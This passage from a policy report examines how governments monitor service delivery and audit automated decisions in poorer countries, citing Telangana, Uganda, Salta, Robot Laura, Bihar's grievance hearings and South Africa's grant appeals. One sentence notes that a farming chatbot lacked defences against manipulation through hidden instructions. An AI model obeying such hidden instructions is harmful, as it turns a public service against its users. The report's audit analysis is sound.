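The most encouraging results come from Telangana, the Indian state that used the Samagra Vedika software to check ration cards. In a separate programme, the state paid nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million farmers. For *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) told officials in randomly chosen areas that phone calls to farmers would measure how well they delivered the money. The number of farmers who never received their payment fell by 7.8% in those areas. The effect is small, since more than nine in ten of the farmers who would have missed out still did, but the monitoring was very cheap. J-PAL's *Using Cell Phones to Monitor the Delivery of Government Payments to Farmers in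 India* puts the cost at 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered and reports that more farmers were also paid on time.

A farmer knows for certain whether the money arrived, but other programmes have asked citizens to do harder things. In Java, Olken also tried to strengthen the village meetings at which officials explained their spending. Villagers there consider it rude to attend uninvited, so the project handed out 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing barely changed. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, while missing materials did not fall. Workers had good reason to fight for their own pay, but each villager lost very little from a thinner layer of rock.

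Some villages also received anonymous comment forms. These seem to have reduced theft when schools distributed them, but not when neighbourhood heads did, apparently because the heads gave them to people who liked the project.

India's rural employment scheme (MGNREGA) shows a similar split between wages and materials. The law behind the scheme requires "social audits", in which villagers help check official records. Aiyar and Kapoor Mehta (2019), in *Spectators or Participants*, describe Andhra Pradesh as the only state to have made them a regular institution, with six rounds in more than 21,000 village councils after 2006. A semi-autonomous agency ran the audits, which Pande (2022), in *State led Social Audits*, considers an important step.

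Afridi and Iversen (2014), in *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery*, used official reports to track results as the audits continued. They found no clear increase in employment. The amount lost in each wage-related irregularity fell modestly, but irregularities involving materials became more common. There was no randomised comparison, so this increase may partly reflect auditors getting better at finding such problems. Officials may also have moved their theft to where villagers had less reason to look. Either way, the results are disappointing for audits that had a legal mandate, wide coverage and their own agency.

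Community monitoring owes much of its reputation to Björkman and Svensson's 2009 study of 50 rural clinics in Uganda, which VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?* calls a landmark. The study found that giving villagers information about their clinic and helping them organise improved care and reduced child deaths.

*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) tested the approach again in a trial covering 187 Ugandan clinics and 7,288 households. Facilitators gave villagers and staff a report card comparing their clinic with others in the district. Each group drew up a plan, then the two met to agree on what both would do. The facilitators spent several days around each clinic and returned every six months, which took much more work than a phone call.

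After 20 months, villagers weren't monitoring staff more closely or using the clinics more, and child mortality had not fallen. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small effects on these outcomes. Care did improve slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations, and shortages of important drugs became 5.9 percentage points less common. Raffler and colleagues think the programme influenced staff directly, without pressure from villagers.

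The results may differ from the earlier study's partly because deaths of children under five in Uganda had fallen from 117 per 1,000 births in 2004 to 59 in 2014, which left less room for improvement. In the areas of the newer trial where child mortality was highest at the start, the programme did reduce deaths. Villagers also had no power to discipline staff, who could plausibly blame their problems on a ministry that sent too few drugs. The effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large where local government officials attended the meetings, but the officials were not assigned at random and may have attended where staff were already keener to improve.

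### Which parts did the work

The successful programmes combined several parts, and few studies tested one part by itself. Publication was tested alone in Uganda, where a civil society organisation graded the job performance of politicians in 20 districts but gave the results to the constituents of only some of them, chosen at random. *Information Dissemination, Competitive Pressure, and Politician Performance between Elections* (Grossman and Michelitch, 2018) found that these politicians performed better, but only where elections were competitive, and that public services did not improve even there.

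Weaker evidence from Brazil suggests that publicity can help. In municipalities with AM radio, corruption fell by 7.5% for each neighbouring municipality that had previously been audited, but there was no clear effect in those without local media. Presumably mayors heard about their neighbours' audits on the radio and became more careful.

The mayors probably feared the courts. Avis and colleagues found that an audit raised the chance of a police crackdown or a conviction by about 20%, mostly in municipalities with a court district. Using a model of mayors' incentives, they attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of these penalties. That share depends on the model's assumptions, but penalties also seem to matter in the other programmes. The effects in Java and Gujarat were largest among the people with most to lose, and villagers in Uganda had little power to punish their clinic's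 staff.

| Part | Closest test | How well it isolates the part |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that a check is coming | Java's road audits and Telangana's phone calls | Well, because only some officials received the warning |
| Random selection | Brazil's lotteries | Poorly, because there was no comparison with audits that officials chose |
| Auditors whom the audited don't pay | Gujarat's pollution audits | Poorly, because re-checks and higher fees came with it |
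| Re-checks | Gujarat's pollution audits | Poorly, for the same reason |
| Publication | Uganda's scorecards for politicians | Well, because the organisation graded every politician |
| A consequence someone will impose | Courts in Brazil and elections in Java | Partly, because places with courts or elections may differ in other ways |

Random selection has the weakest support as a way of changing behaviour. Gujarat's pollution board did better when it chose its own inspection targets. Random selection is more useful for measurement, and it stops officials from steering auditors towards their best work.

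### What carries over to automated decisions

Much of the benefit in Java, Brazil and Telangana came from people behaving better because they expected a check. Software with a faulty rule will refuse the same claimants whether or not an audit is due. The prospect of an audit can influence only the people who set the rules and run the system, perhaps by making them test it properly before launch.

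However, a finding from an audit of automated decisions can be worth more than the discovery that a village used too little gravel on one road, because fixing a badly worded question on a benefits form can prevent thousands of wrong refusals. Such an audit therefore has to justify its cost mainly by what it finds and what the agency then fixes, and the savings in Java are a poor guide to its value.

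**Random selection** is easy to apply to AI systems because their decisions are numerous and already on file, and a small sample is enough to estimate an error rate. A government could also use a lottery to decide which systems to audit, as Brazil does with municipalities. If it drew six of its 60 systems each year, about a third would be audited at least once in four years, and no ministry could submit only its best system. The systems that can do the most harm, such as those deciding who gets food, should be audited every year regardless of the draw.

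**Independent payment** also applies to AI audits, because AI auditors face the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's. New York's law on hiring tools leaves employers to arrange their own bias audits. A finance ministry or national audit office could instead collect the fees and assign the auditors. Finding enough auditors is difficult. Gujarat had 42 firms working in the first year of the trial, while a small country may have no company that audits AI. For many systems, though, experienced caseworkers from another region could do the audits, since their pay doesn't depend on the office they are checking.

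Decisions are easier to re-check than pollution, because a factory's emissions change from day to day while a closed file stays the same. If one group of officers had decided 1,825 files afresh, a second group could repeat a random 20% (365 files) in about 18 officer-days. The second group must not see the first group's answers. Some re-checks should include a visit or a call, in case both groups relied on the same faulty record.

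**Publication** carries over to AI only in part. A published error rate can embarrass a minister where the press is free and elections are competitive, but a widow can't learn from it whether her own refusal was a mistake. She has as strong a personal stake in the answer as Java's road workers had in their wages, but she can act on it only if the agency tells her that it refused her and why. Telangana gave families no notice when it cancelled their ration cards. Staff can also blame the software for a bad decision, much as Uganda's clinic staff could blame the ministry.

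**Consequences** are harder to transfer to AI. Prosecutors can charge a mayor who steals, but a badly chosen threshold is rarely a crime. It is closer to what Brazil's auditors call mismanagement, such as incomplete paperwork or badly stored food and medical equipment. Past audits there reduced mismanagement by an estimated 2.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 10% fall to a 6% rise, so they may have had no effect on it. Someone who controls money is more likely to get a faulty rule changed. A ministry can withhold a supplier's payment until the system passes a test, and a finance ministry can withhold money from an agency in much the same way.

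Overseers should also expect problems to move to whatever they don't check, as may have happened in Andhra Pradesh. An agency that has to report its wrong refusals could reduce them by approving nearly everyone or by leaving difficult claims undecided, so an audit should also measure wrong approvals and long delays.

The biggest difference is the evidence an error leaves. Olken's engineers could dig into the road itself, which paperwork couldn't alter, but a wrongful refusal may leave only an entry in the agency's own log. If the agency kept that log, it can phone a random sample of the people it refused, as Telangana did with its farmers. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 calls would take one person about 31 working days. A caller can't settle every claim, but can ask whether the family really owns the car listed in the database.

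Phone calls will miss people who have no phone, who gave up before applying, or whom the system never considered. Surveyors can find them by going door to door in randomly chosen places, as they did in Jharkhand. It would be cheaper to add a few questions to a household survey that the statistics office already runs, asking people whether they have tried to claim a benefit and what happened.

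## Audits of AI systems done on small budgets

Researchers have checked roads, factories and village accounts in poorer countries far more thoroughly than they have checked AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for independent audits and assessments of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than twenty in ten years. In Latin America alone, researchers have listed 234 public-sector algorithms, but for most of them they could not find out whether the algorithm is still in use.

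The count is rough. To be that low, it must treat two programmes that each covered about a dozen systems or more as single entries. It includes studies of commercial face recognition in India but omits the audits by Brazil's CGU and TCU of the INSS's automatic decisions, perhaps because that software is mostly rule-based. *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* (Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda, 2023) mentions a 2018 World Wide Web Foundation review of a system in Argentina, which the count also omits.

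Eticas, the auditing organisation that produced the count, did much of the work it lists and has an interest in showing that audits are rare. But a few omissions can't explain a gap this wide. The paper mentions at least 18 government systems in Latin America that outsiders have examined in some way. Even if all of them are on the list of 234, they make up only about 8% of it.

### A child-welfare model with a score of 0.94

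In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that a Latin American ministry was using to find children at risk. The model combines 280 variables from seven official sources to score 3.9 million children. Every month it produces lists for child-protection offices in pilot areas, with alerts for the 5% of children who have the highest scores. An international funder prompted the audit, and the auditors got broad access to the data under a confidentiality agreement.

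The model's headline result was 0.94 on a common measure called the area under the ROC curve. This means that, given one child whom the authorities later separated from their family and one whom they didn't, the model will give the separated child the higher score 94% of the time. Such a high result can mislead because separation is rare, affecting about 3 in every 1,000 children. At the cut-off that triggers an alert, the model detected 73% of these cases. Among 100,000 children, that would be about 220 of roughly 300 separations.

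| | Separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only 219 of the 5,000 flagged children (about 4%) are true cases, and the model misses 81 of the 300 true cases (27%). A caseworker told only that the model scored 0.94 could easily believe that most flagged children were in danger and that unflagged children were safe.

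A flagged child is about 15 times as likely as the average child to be separated, so the model could still be a sensible guide to which families to visit first, but it would be a terrible basis for removing a child. Unflagged children are at low risk (about 1 in 1,200), but there are so many of them that they account for more than a quarter of the cases.

All of these figures measure separation from the family, not abuse or neglect. The developers considered five possible targets and chose separation because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious harm without entering a separation programme, because the programme has no room, a judge decides otherwise or nobody reports the case. The model therefore flags children who resemble the agency's past cases, and improving its score would not help it find children the agency tends to overlook.

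The auditors also found that the model scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children with no information about their parents, although the developers had left both groups out of its training and testing. It takes little skill to check for this by comparing the children in the training data with those on the monthly lists.

The audit also found that Indigenous children got higher scores than other children, even though the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model. Children with a relative who had been through the child-protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high score. These differences could reflect real differences in risk, or whom the agency has watched most closely in the past. To tell which, auditors would need to know how often the scores were right in each group, and the audit recommended that analysis.

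### A hospital warning system in Brazil

Robot Laura is a commercial system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse. It uses a patient's last five sets of vital signs to estimate the risk of death in hospital, and by 2021 it had processed 8.6 million visits in 40 Brazilian hospitals and clinics. The company volunteered for an audit, which the Inter-American Development Bank commissioned from Eticas and published in full.

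Two researchers and an academic adviser did the audit, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura Auditoria algorítmica* (2021). They held their first interviews with the company in March 2021, and the report came out that December. They interviewed developers and hospital staff and analysed 2,874 patient records from one hospital, each with the system's prediction and the patient's outcome.

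For patients aged 18 to 39, high-risk predictions were right for 68% of the men but only 39% of the women. The system also missed a 43% larger share of deaths among women in that age group than in the auditors' comparison group. Because few young patients die, these estimates probably rest on a small number of deaths, and the true gaps could be quite different. Still, they are a good reason to warn staff and collect more data.

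An earlier study of about 121,000 hospital visits had reported a score of 0.96 for the best of several candidate models, on the same measure as the child-welfare model's 0.94. The earlier studies had not compared results for different groups of patients. The audit made that comparison with less than 3% as many records as the 121,000-visit study and found a possible problem.

The audit covered only version 1.0 of the system, from 2017, which the company was already changing. It also didn't measure whether the warnings saved lives, so a hospital deciding whether to buy the system would need other evidence.

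### Assessments with willing developers

Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas assessed thirteen AI projects in Africa and Asia with GIZ, Germany's development agency. The projects included landslide warnings in Rwanda, a chatbot for government services in Kenya and crop mapping in Telangana. Martín Zamorano, González Vizuet and colleagues (2024) tested the method on seven of the projects in 2023 and set it out in *Responsible AI Assessments*. An assessor holds a call to learn what the system does, goes through a list of questions with the developers, examines the data and model where possible, and writes a report on the risks and how to reduce them. The guide is free to reuse, and GIZ's *Five FAIR Forward products for institutions, governments and development partners* (2026) lists this "ethics check" among the products GIZ offers to governments.

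The assessments produced practical advice. A project in Uganda that estimates coffee yields from photographs needed more balanced data on men and women, and had to anonymise farmers' records before releasing them. A farming advice service in Kenya and India had checked its answers carefully but had no structured defence against people who try to manipulate a chatbot with hidden instructions.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the thirteen systems as deployed, but also say that most were at an early stage, with developers still preparing the data. Fixes cost little at that stage, but there are no real decisions to check. The guide warns that an assessment isn't an audit and can't replace one. A ministry could reasonably use the guide before launching a system, but would still have to measure the system's errors afterwards.

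GobLab, the Chilean university laboratory that helped write ethical requirements into public tenders, has worked with agencies on more than a dozen models already in use. It checks the models for bias and transparency and publishes a summary of each case rather than a full audit report. Publishing only summaries has probably made agencies more willing to take part, but it gives outsiders less to check.

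GobLab also keeps a public list of the algorithms that Chile's government uses. *Government automated decision-making*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, calls Chile's list a very good example, but notes that there are only about 80 such lists worldwide and that most give too little information to judge how well the systems work. Even a short entry is useful because it shows an auditor which system to ask about.

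### A pregnancy prediction in Salta

Auditors can sometimes find a serious fault without any cooperation. In 2018, the governor of Salta, a province in northern Argentina, said on television that a system built with Microsoft could identify by name and address, five or six years ahead, a girl who was "86% predestined" to become pregnant as a teenager. The developers claimed the model was right 98.2% of the time.

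A Microsoft employee had posted a description of the method online. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires's Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (LIAA) read it and published a short review, *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019). They had no access to the data, but they could show from the description alone that the accuracy figure was meaningless.

Developers normally train a model on some records and test it on separate ones. Few of the girls in Salta's survey had been pregnant, so the developer used a standard technique to create extra records of pregnant girls, each a slightly altered version of a real one. The technique is legitimate if the test records are set aside first. The developer created the extra records before doing so, which meant that near-copies of the same girl's record could end up in both the training and test data.

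Suppose the technique made five near-copies of each record, and the developer then randomly set aside 30% of all records for the test. For any record in the test set, the chance that the other five versions were all in the test set too would be about 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. Almost every pregnant girl's record in the test set would therefore have a near-copy in the training data. The model could score very well by memorizing those near-copies and still be useless for girls whose records were not in the data.

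The data were also unsuited to predicting future pregnancies. The survey recorded girls' current circumstances and whether they were or had been pregnant. Predicting a pregnancy five years ahead would require information collected five years before it. A model trained on Salta's survey could at best estimate which girls were or had been pregnant.

According to Pedace and colleagues, the provincial ministry replied that its current model was tested on independent data and regularly retrained. That may be true, but the ministry didn't publish the data or the model, so nobody outside it could check. Retraining on the same kind of survey also doesn't solve the timing problem, because the survey doesn't provide information from five years earlier.

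This review was probably the cheapest of the audits, but it depended on the developer's public description of the method. That description later disappeared from its original page. Pedace and colleagues don't know why, but they found an archived copy.

### Telangana's refusal

Amnesty International had much less success auditing Samagra Vedika, the software that wrongly deprived families in Telangana of their food rations. Telangana's officials refused requests for the code and data, saying that a private company, Posidex Technologies, had rights over them. Amnesty tried to get round this by testing EntityMatch, the general-purpose Posidex product on which the state's system is based (Amnesty International, 2024).

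The researchers planned to test this record-matching software on invented records whose correct matches they knew, and count how often it merged records of different people or failed to link records of the same person. By varying the names and addresses, they could have checked whether it made more mistakes with some groups than others. For example, they could have tested whether it would confuse a "Syed Ali" with a "Syed Hyder Ali", as happened to one family in Hyderabad.

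The auditors never ran the test, because the software cost too much and buying it might have required signing a confidentiality agreement. After a year, they published the design of the audit instead. Even a completed test would not have measured Telangana's own error rate, because the state's version of the software may use different settings and its real records are messier than the invented ones the test would have used.

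The year's work did produce some useful lessons. Officials in India almost always refuse to release data, but journalists and independent researchers had obtained descriptions of how the state's data were organised, and auditors could use these to design realistic invented records. According to Amnesty International, nearly all successful outside audits have examined software that the agency built or owned. A ministry that buys software without securing access for auditors therefore shuts out outsiders as well as its own staff.

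The Reuters Institute's *How journalists can hold algorithms accountable in India* suggests starting with the people affected, then requesting contracts, user manuals and evaluation reports. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025) collects methods from its own investigations. Both are cheap places to begin, but a legal right to information does not guarantee access to it. A reporter working on Indian welfare algorithms with the Pulitzer Center won an appeal for official files but never received them.

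### What each method can find

Galdon Clavell and Magaard give no prices for their audits, so the methods are easier to compare by what they require.

| Method | What it needs | Skills and time | What it can find | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a published method (Salta) | A technical description | Machine-learning specialists | Invalid tests and unsuitable data | The real error rate |
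| Guided assessment (GIZ) | Willing developers and their documents | An assessor and local experts; calls and a review session | Design faults that are still cheap to fix | Errors in actual use |
| Analysis of past predictions (Robot Laura) | A few thousand records with outcomes | Two researchers and an adviser; about nine months | Unequal errors between groups | Whether the system helps people |
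| Full access to data (child welfare) | A ministry's agreement and strict confidentiality | Statisticians who understand the programme; some months | Wrong targets, missed cases and untested groups | Harm that never enters the records |
| Invented records (Telangana, not completed) | A copy of the software | Engineers; a year without finishing | Which kinds of people the software confuses | How many real people lost benefits |

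A government with little money could read the developer's own description of the system before paying for anything else. If the supplier can't say which records it used for testing and how it kept them separate from the training data, the government has learned something important from a few emails. It could then ask for a table of predictions and outcomes, split by age, sex and region. Many agencies could produce this table from their own logs, and a statistician could analyse it without seeing the model.

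Visits to a random sample of families would have measured Telangana's wrong cancellations more directly than any of these methods, and would not have required access to the supplier's trade secrets.

### Whether anyone fixed the faults

It is much easier to find out what these audits discovered than what happened next.

The ministry received the child-welfare report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether the ministry adopted any of the recommendations, but they assume the model is still scoring children.

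The Inter-American Development Bank says the company learned about possible improvements from the audit of Robot Laura, but it doesn't say that the company made them. The GIZ assessments reportedly led developers to take concrete action, but the paper's examples are of advice given to them, and the assessors concede that following it depended on each team's commitment and resources.

In Salta, the closest thing to a documented correction is the ministry's claim that it used independent test data, and that claim may have been only a defence. WIRED's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That ‘Predicted’ Teen Pregnancy* (2022) reports that it was unclear whether the programme had ever been suspended. In Telangana, rights groups were still calling for an audit and for the state to disclose how the software worked, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop illegal unified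 card plan*.

Technical experts appointed in a lawsuit over facial recognition in Buenos Aires found that officials had searched for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list of fugitives the system was supposed to use. A judge declared the system unconstitutional in 2022, the clearest consequence of any of these audits. Unlike the other auditors, the experts had the support of a judge who could order the city to open its records and could act on their findings.

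Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that publication turns an audit into accountability. They contrast Robot Laura, whose published audit informed the company and a regional policy programme, with the child-welfare audit, which was more alarming but remained secret. This comparison can't show that publication leads to repairs, because nobody has documented repairs to either system and the ministry may have quietly fixed some faults in the child-welfare model. The company had also volunteered for its audit, so it may have been more willing to listen from the start.

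Publication lets outsiders find out whether anything changed. A hospital that has read the Robot Laura audit, for example, can ask the company for newer figures on young women. Parents in the unnamed country don't know their government has an audit of its child-welfare model, so they can't ask about the cases the model missed.

An institution should decide to publish an audit's findings before the audit starts, since it is least likely to release a report once it knows the findings are bad. Medical research offers some support for this. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials in which 57% reported benefits before researchers had to register their plans in advance, compared with 8% afterwards. Other changes in medicine may have contributed, but the drop is so large that selective reporting was probably a big part of the problem.

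Compulsory publication could also make agencies refuse to cooperate. GIZ's developers shared their code and data voluntarily, and might have been more guarded if every weakness would be published online. A sensible compromise would be to keep early assessments private and publish audits of any system already used to make decisions about people. The agency could have a month to reply and remove personal details, but could not block the report.

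### Money, obligation or capacity

These cases also support Eticas's claim that poorer countries lack money and legal duties for AI audits, rather than capacity, at least when it comes to finding faults. Two researchers and an adviser audited a hospital system used across Brazil, and a university laboratory found the faults in Salta's test from a public document. Every Eticas audit took place because a funder chose to pay for it, not because a law required it. Telangana's government already had the software and records it needed to run Amnesty's test itself, but nothing obliged it to.

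Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Most audit work by local groups has been in Argentina, Chile, Colombia and India, which have universities and campaign groups with the necessary skills. More money would help such groups grow elsewhere, but a country without any would have to rely on foreign auditors for years.

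When it comes to acting on the results, the claim conflicts with some of the paper's own evidence. In several projects, the most important finding was that the institution lacked the staff or authority to respond to its system's output. In the child-welfare figures, 5,000 of every 100,000 children are flagged. If a visit takes half a day, seeing them all would take 2,500 days, or nearly a year's work for 12 caseworkers. The ministry can learn from an audit that about 4% of those visits will find a true case, but it would still need the caseworkers to make them.

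Even so, many of the recommended fixes needed very little capacity. The ministry could have told caseworkers that the model misses a quarter of cases, and stopped using it to score teenagers, a group it had never been tested on. Robot Laura's company already adjusts its alert thresholds with each hospital's doctors, so it could have warned them about younger women in one more conversation. If nobody made these changes, a staff shortage does little to excuse it. An auditor could make such failures harder to hide by listing the fixes an agency can make within a month separately from those that need new staff or money, and checking the first list again after a month.

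## Complaints, appeals and court cases

By auditing a random sample, an agency can estimate how many people it has wrongly refused, but it can't identify most of them. Many of those people know the refusal was wrong, or would know if someone told them the reason for it. Complaints and appeals can therefore reveal errors that officials would never have the resources to look for.

Complaints, appeals and court cases rarely uncover most errors. Suppose an agency makes a million automated decisions a year and wrongly refuses 50,000 applications. If one in ten of those applicants complains, 45,000 errors go unreported. Wrongful approvals are even less likely to be reported, because the people who benefit from them have no reason to complain.

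### Where people drop out

To get a wrong refusal corrected, a person has to learn of the decision and the reason for it, file a complaint, have it judged by someone who can reverse the decision, and receive the money or service. The agency then has to fix the fault for everyone else it affects.

Some people never file a complaint because they don't know what to dispute. Telangana cancelled ration cards without notice, so a family could lose its food before learning of the decision. A message with only the word "declined" is not much better, because the person can't tell which record to correct.

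Lodging a complaint can be hard. In 2024, Video Volunteers, an Indian group that trains people to film local problems and press officials to fix them, asked 78 people in 11 states to complain through official channels. *Where Do Grievances Go?* (Anand and Singhal, 2025) reports that only 55 managed to file a complaint. In West Bengal, the operator of a toll-free line told callers to send an email. Jharkhand's website accepted complaints but gave no reference number, so nobody could follow them up. Many of the 78 had dealt with officials before, so a farmer who can't read would probably do worse.

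### Appeals that repeat the first check

An appeal is of little use if it only repeats the original check. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about $20) to about 8 million adults with little or no income. People apply online, and software checks their applications against bank records and government databases. The High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) records that the rules barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal. If the software refused a woman because a database still listed her old job, she could appeal but could not submit proof that the job had ended.

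A tribunal of independent professionals decides these appeals, and people wait up to 90 days for an answer. Westerdale reports in *Sassa turns down over 98%* that the tribunal approved about 112,000 of roughly 10 million appeals in one financial year, or about 1%. An official in the social development department credited better checks with detecting people who didn't qualify.

That may be part of the explanation, since many people who appeal are not eligible, and some probably appeal repeatedly. But the judgment also cites a 2021 estimate by a South African research unit that old employment data caused the software to reject about 35% of eligible applicants. The estimate is rough and dated, but if the software was rejecting anything like that share, far more than 1% of appeals should have succeeded had the process worked. The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow.

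The government's lawyers also argued that staff could never replace an online system that reaches 15 million people a month, as Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. They have a point, since the applicants' lawyer put the number of appeals at a million a month, which would occupy about 2,400 officers each handling 20 files a day. But the tribunal could learn whether its decisions were right by having officers investigate a random sample of 1,000 rejected appeals, with fresh evidence from the applicants.

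Even approval did not guarantee payment. The applicants' lawyer told the court that 5% of approved people had gone unpaid for two years.

### Bihar's hearings

Bihar, in eastern India, is one of the country's poorest states and has more than 100 million people. Since June 2016 it has given all of them a legal right to have a complaint about public services heard and decided within 60 working days. The right covers hundreds of programmes, including subsidised food and pensions.

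A dedicated officer from outside the department concerned hears the case. The official responsible must attend, but the complainant doesn't have to. The officer issues a written order and can fine officials up to 5,000 rupees (about $70). The complainant can appeal twice.

The system nearly became another institution that only appeared to work. According to the OECD's *Empowering Citizens Through A Legal Right To Public Grievance Redress*, which largely gives the state's own account, some officers who worried about missing the deadline closed cases by ordering departments to fix a problem, without making sure that they did. Only about 10% of the officials who were supposed to attend hearings turned up. A monitoring team noticed because it read the orders as well as counting them. The government then treated an order as final only if it documented an actual remedy, and attendance rose to over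 90%.

It is unclear how often complainants win. The Government of Bihar's *Lokshikayat* page gives a success rate of nearly 98% at the first hearing stage, but *Something to Complain About* (Sharan and Kumar, 2020) cites a much less favourable study that the IDFC Foundation carried out with the state government.

| Source of the figure | Share of complaints resolved | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Government of Bihar, to February 2026 | 97.7% | 98.2% closed in time |
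| OECD, to September 2018 | 55% of closed cases | 60-day limit |
| IDFC Foundation, cited by Sharan and Kumar | About a third | Not given |
| Anand and Singhal, 2017–2024 | 62% | 278 days on average |

Much of the gap probably exists because the sources count different things. In the 2018 figures, officers had sent 29% of closed cases to other bodies, such as civil courts, and rejected 16%. Leaving those cases out would bring the success rate close to 100%. Anand and Singhal followed complaints from Video Volunteers' own network, so ordinary complainants may do worse. Their overall success rate doesn't match their counts, so their figures are approximate. Even so, 278 days is more than three times the legal limit, which suggests that a case could be officially closed long before anyone fixed the problem.

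Anand and Singhal found that India's central complaints portal, which has no such hearings, resolved 44% of their complaints in 137 days on average. The comparison is rough because the two systems handled different complaints, but Bihar's hearings seem to have been slower and more effective.

They were also fairly cheap for the state. The law created 102 posts for hearing officers, and people filed more than 500,000 complaints in the first three years, or about 1,600 a year per post. At that rate, about three officers could handle the 5,000 complaints in the example above, although officials from the benefits agency would also have to attend the hearings.

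### Help with complaining

Complainants bear much of the cost of Bihar's system. Sharan and Kumar report that travel and food came to about 140 rupees per hearing, or three-quarters of a day's minimum wage for unskilled work. Each hearing also took a whole day, and the average complaint needed 2.5 hearings. Someone who attended them all would therefore lose the equivalent of more than four days' pay, or about $12, which is more than a $10 monthly benefit.

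Sharan and Kumar tested whether help would lead more people to complain. They phoned 1,487 elected ward members from the Scheduled Castes, the groups at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy. Each represented a small neighbourhood where water or sanitation projects had not begun, often because a more powerful village head was holding back the money. The researchers told a random half about the complaint system and offered to file a complaint for them.

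The offer raised the share who complained by 41 percentage points. In a smaller test, information alone raised it by only 7 points. Three to four months later, 32% of the ward members who got the offer said a project had started, compared with 26% of the others. That is about one extra project for every six extra complaints.

The whole effort cost about $11,300, or roughly $38 per extra complaint. That was only 2 or 3 cents for each dollar of public works. The cost would be higher relative to a claim of $10 a month, but a successful complaint would still repay it within four months.

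The trial is good evidence that people complain more when someone files for them. It is weaker evidence about automated benefits, because the complainants were local politicians and their dispute was usually with a person they could pressure rather than a database. Neighbouring wards also started more projects, though few of their representatives complained. Village heads there may have acted because they feared complaints, but the threat of a complaint would not change what software does.

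Only 3% of complaints in Bihar came through the call centre, though a telephone hotline may seem a cheaper form of help. When Sharan and Kumar piloted phone complaints with ward members, the young urban operators and the barely literate callers struggled to understand each other. The five people who tested Bihar's system for Video Volunteers all preferred the toll-free line, but they had more practice at describing a problem in official terms.

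A help desk would suit most people better if its staff could write down a complaint in the person's own words, see why the person was refused, and print a receipt with a hearing date. South Africa has begun putting kiosks in grant offices to help people apply. The applicants' lawyer told the appeal court that the kiosks were only pilots and that people could not get walk-in help at every office.

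### Rules that protect people by default

Agencies can also make mistakes less harmful for people who never manage to complain. One useful rule bars an agency from cutting off a benefit until it has told the person why, given them time to respond, and had someone check any disputed facts. Another requires payments to continue while an appeal is pending.

Suppose an agency plans to stop a $10 monthly benefit for 10,000 people and is wrong about 1,000 of them. Giving everyone a month's notice means paying $90,000 to people who don't qualify. The agency will save the same amount every month afterwards, so the delay costs it only a twelfth of the first year's savings.

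Suppose 1,500 people dispute the decision, of whom 900 qualify and 600 don't. Working together, officers could check those files in 75 working days. If payments continue for three months, the 600 who don't qualify will receive $18,000. If appeals take nine months, as complaints did in Anand and Singhal's Bihar sample, they will receive $54,000, and more people will have a reason to appeal just to keep the money. So fast decisions are the best protection against abuse of this rule. An agency could also make an exception for strong evidence of deliberate fraud, such as one person claiming under ten names, if it held a hearing within days.

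Neither rule helps new applicants much, because they have no payments to continue. If their appeal succeeds, the agency can backdate the benefit.

The burden of proof matters to both groups. If a database shows that a family owns a car, the agency should have to show that the record belongs to that family, because it can look up the registration far more easily than the family can prove it has no car. But applicants should bear some of the burden too. They know more than the state does about their casual earnings, and can reasonably be asked to explain them.

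South Africa's Treasury argues that strict checks are needed to protect a limited budget from fraud and mistaken payments. It told the appeal court that the wider changes the applicants wanted would cost an extra R93–109 billion a year. But most of that sum would pay for a larger grant and a higher income limit. Paying the current grant to another million eligible people would cost about R4.4 billion.

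Even R4.4 billion is a significant cost. Every wrongful refusal saves the government money, so an agency with a fixed budget may have little incentive to find its errors.

### Courts

A court can change a system for everyone at once, including people who don't know it has affected them. In Buenos Aires, the city improperly looked up about 15,000 people with its facial recognition system, and they had no way to know. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how the searches came to light because two civil-society organisations, ODIA and CELS, sued.

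The judge who ruled against that system in 2022 objected that the city was using it without the oversight that its own law required. The ruling did not ban facial recognition. After an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023, the city could still restart the system if it added the missing safeguards.

Kenya's courts also objected to missing safeguards in Huduma Namba, a plan to give every resident a single identity number linked to biometric data. In January 2020 the High Court let the plan continue only if the government adopted proper rules to protect the data, and barred it from collecting DNA and location coordinates. In October 2021 the court ruled that the government had issued the new identity cards unlawfully, because it had not first assessed the risks to people's data. A later government dropped Huduma Namba but introduced a similar scheme, Maisha Namba, which campaigners also challenged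 in court. The rulings set conditions for later schemes, but the groups that won them still had to monitor whether the government complied.

In a Colombian access-to-information case, the government had refused to release the source code of CoronApp, its COVID-19 app. The Constitutional Court's *Sentencia T-067 de 2025* (2025) held that officials had neither identified a legal basis for secrecy nor shown that disclosure would cause specific harm outweighing its benefits. The court ordered them to release the code. The ruling put the burden of proof on the state, which especially helps people who can't prove what is wrong with a system because they can't see inside it.

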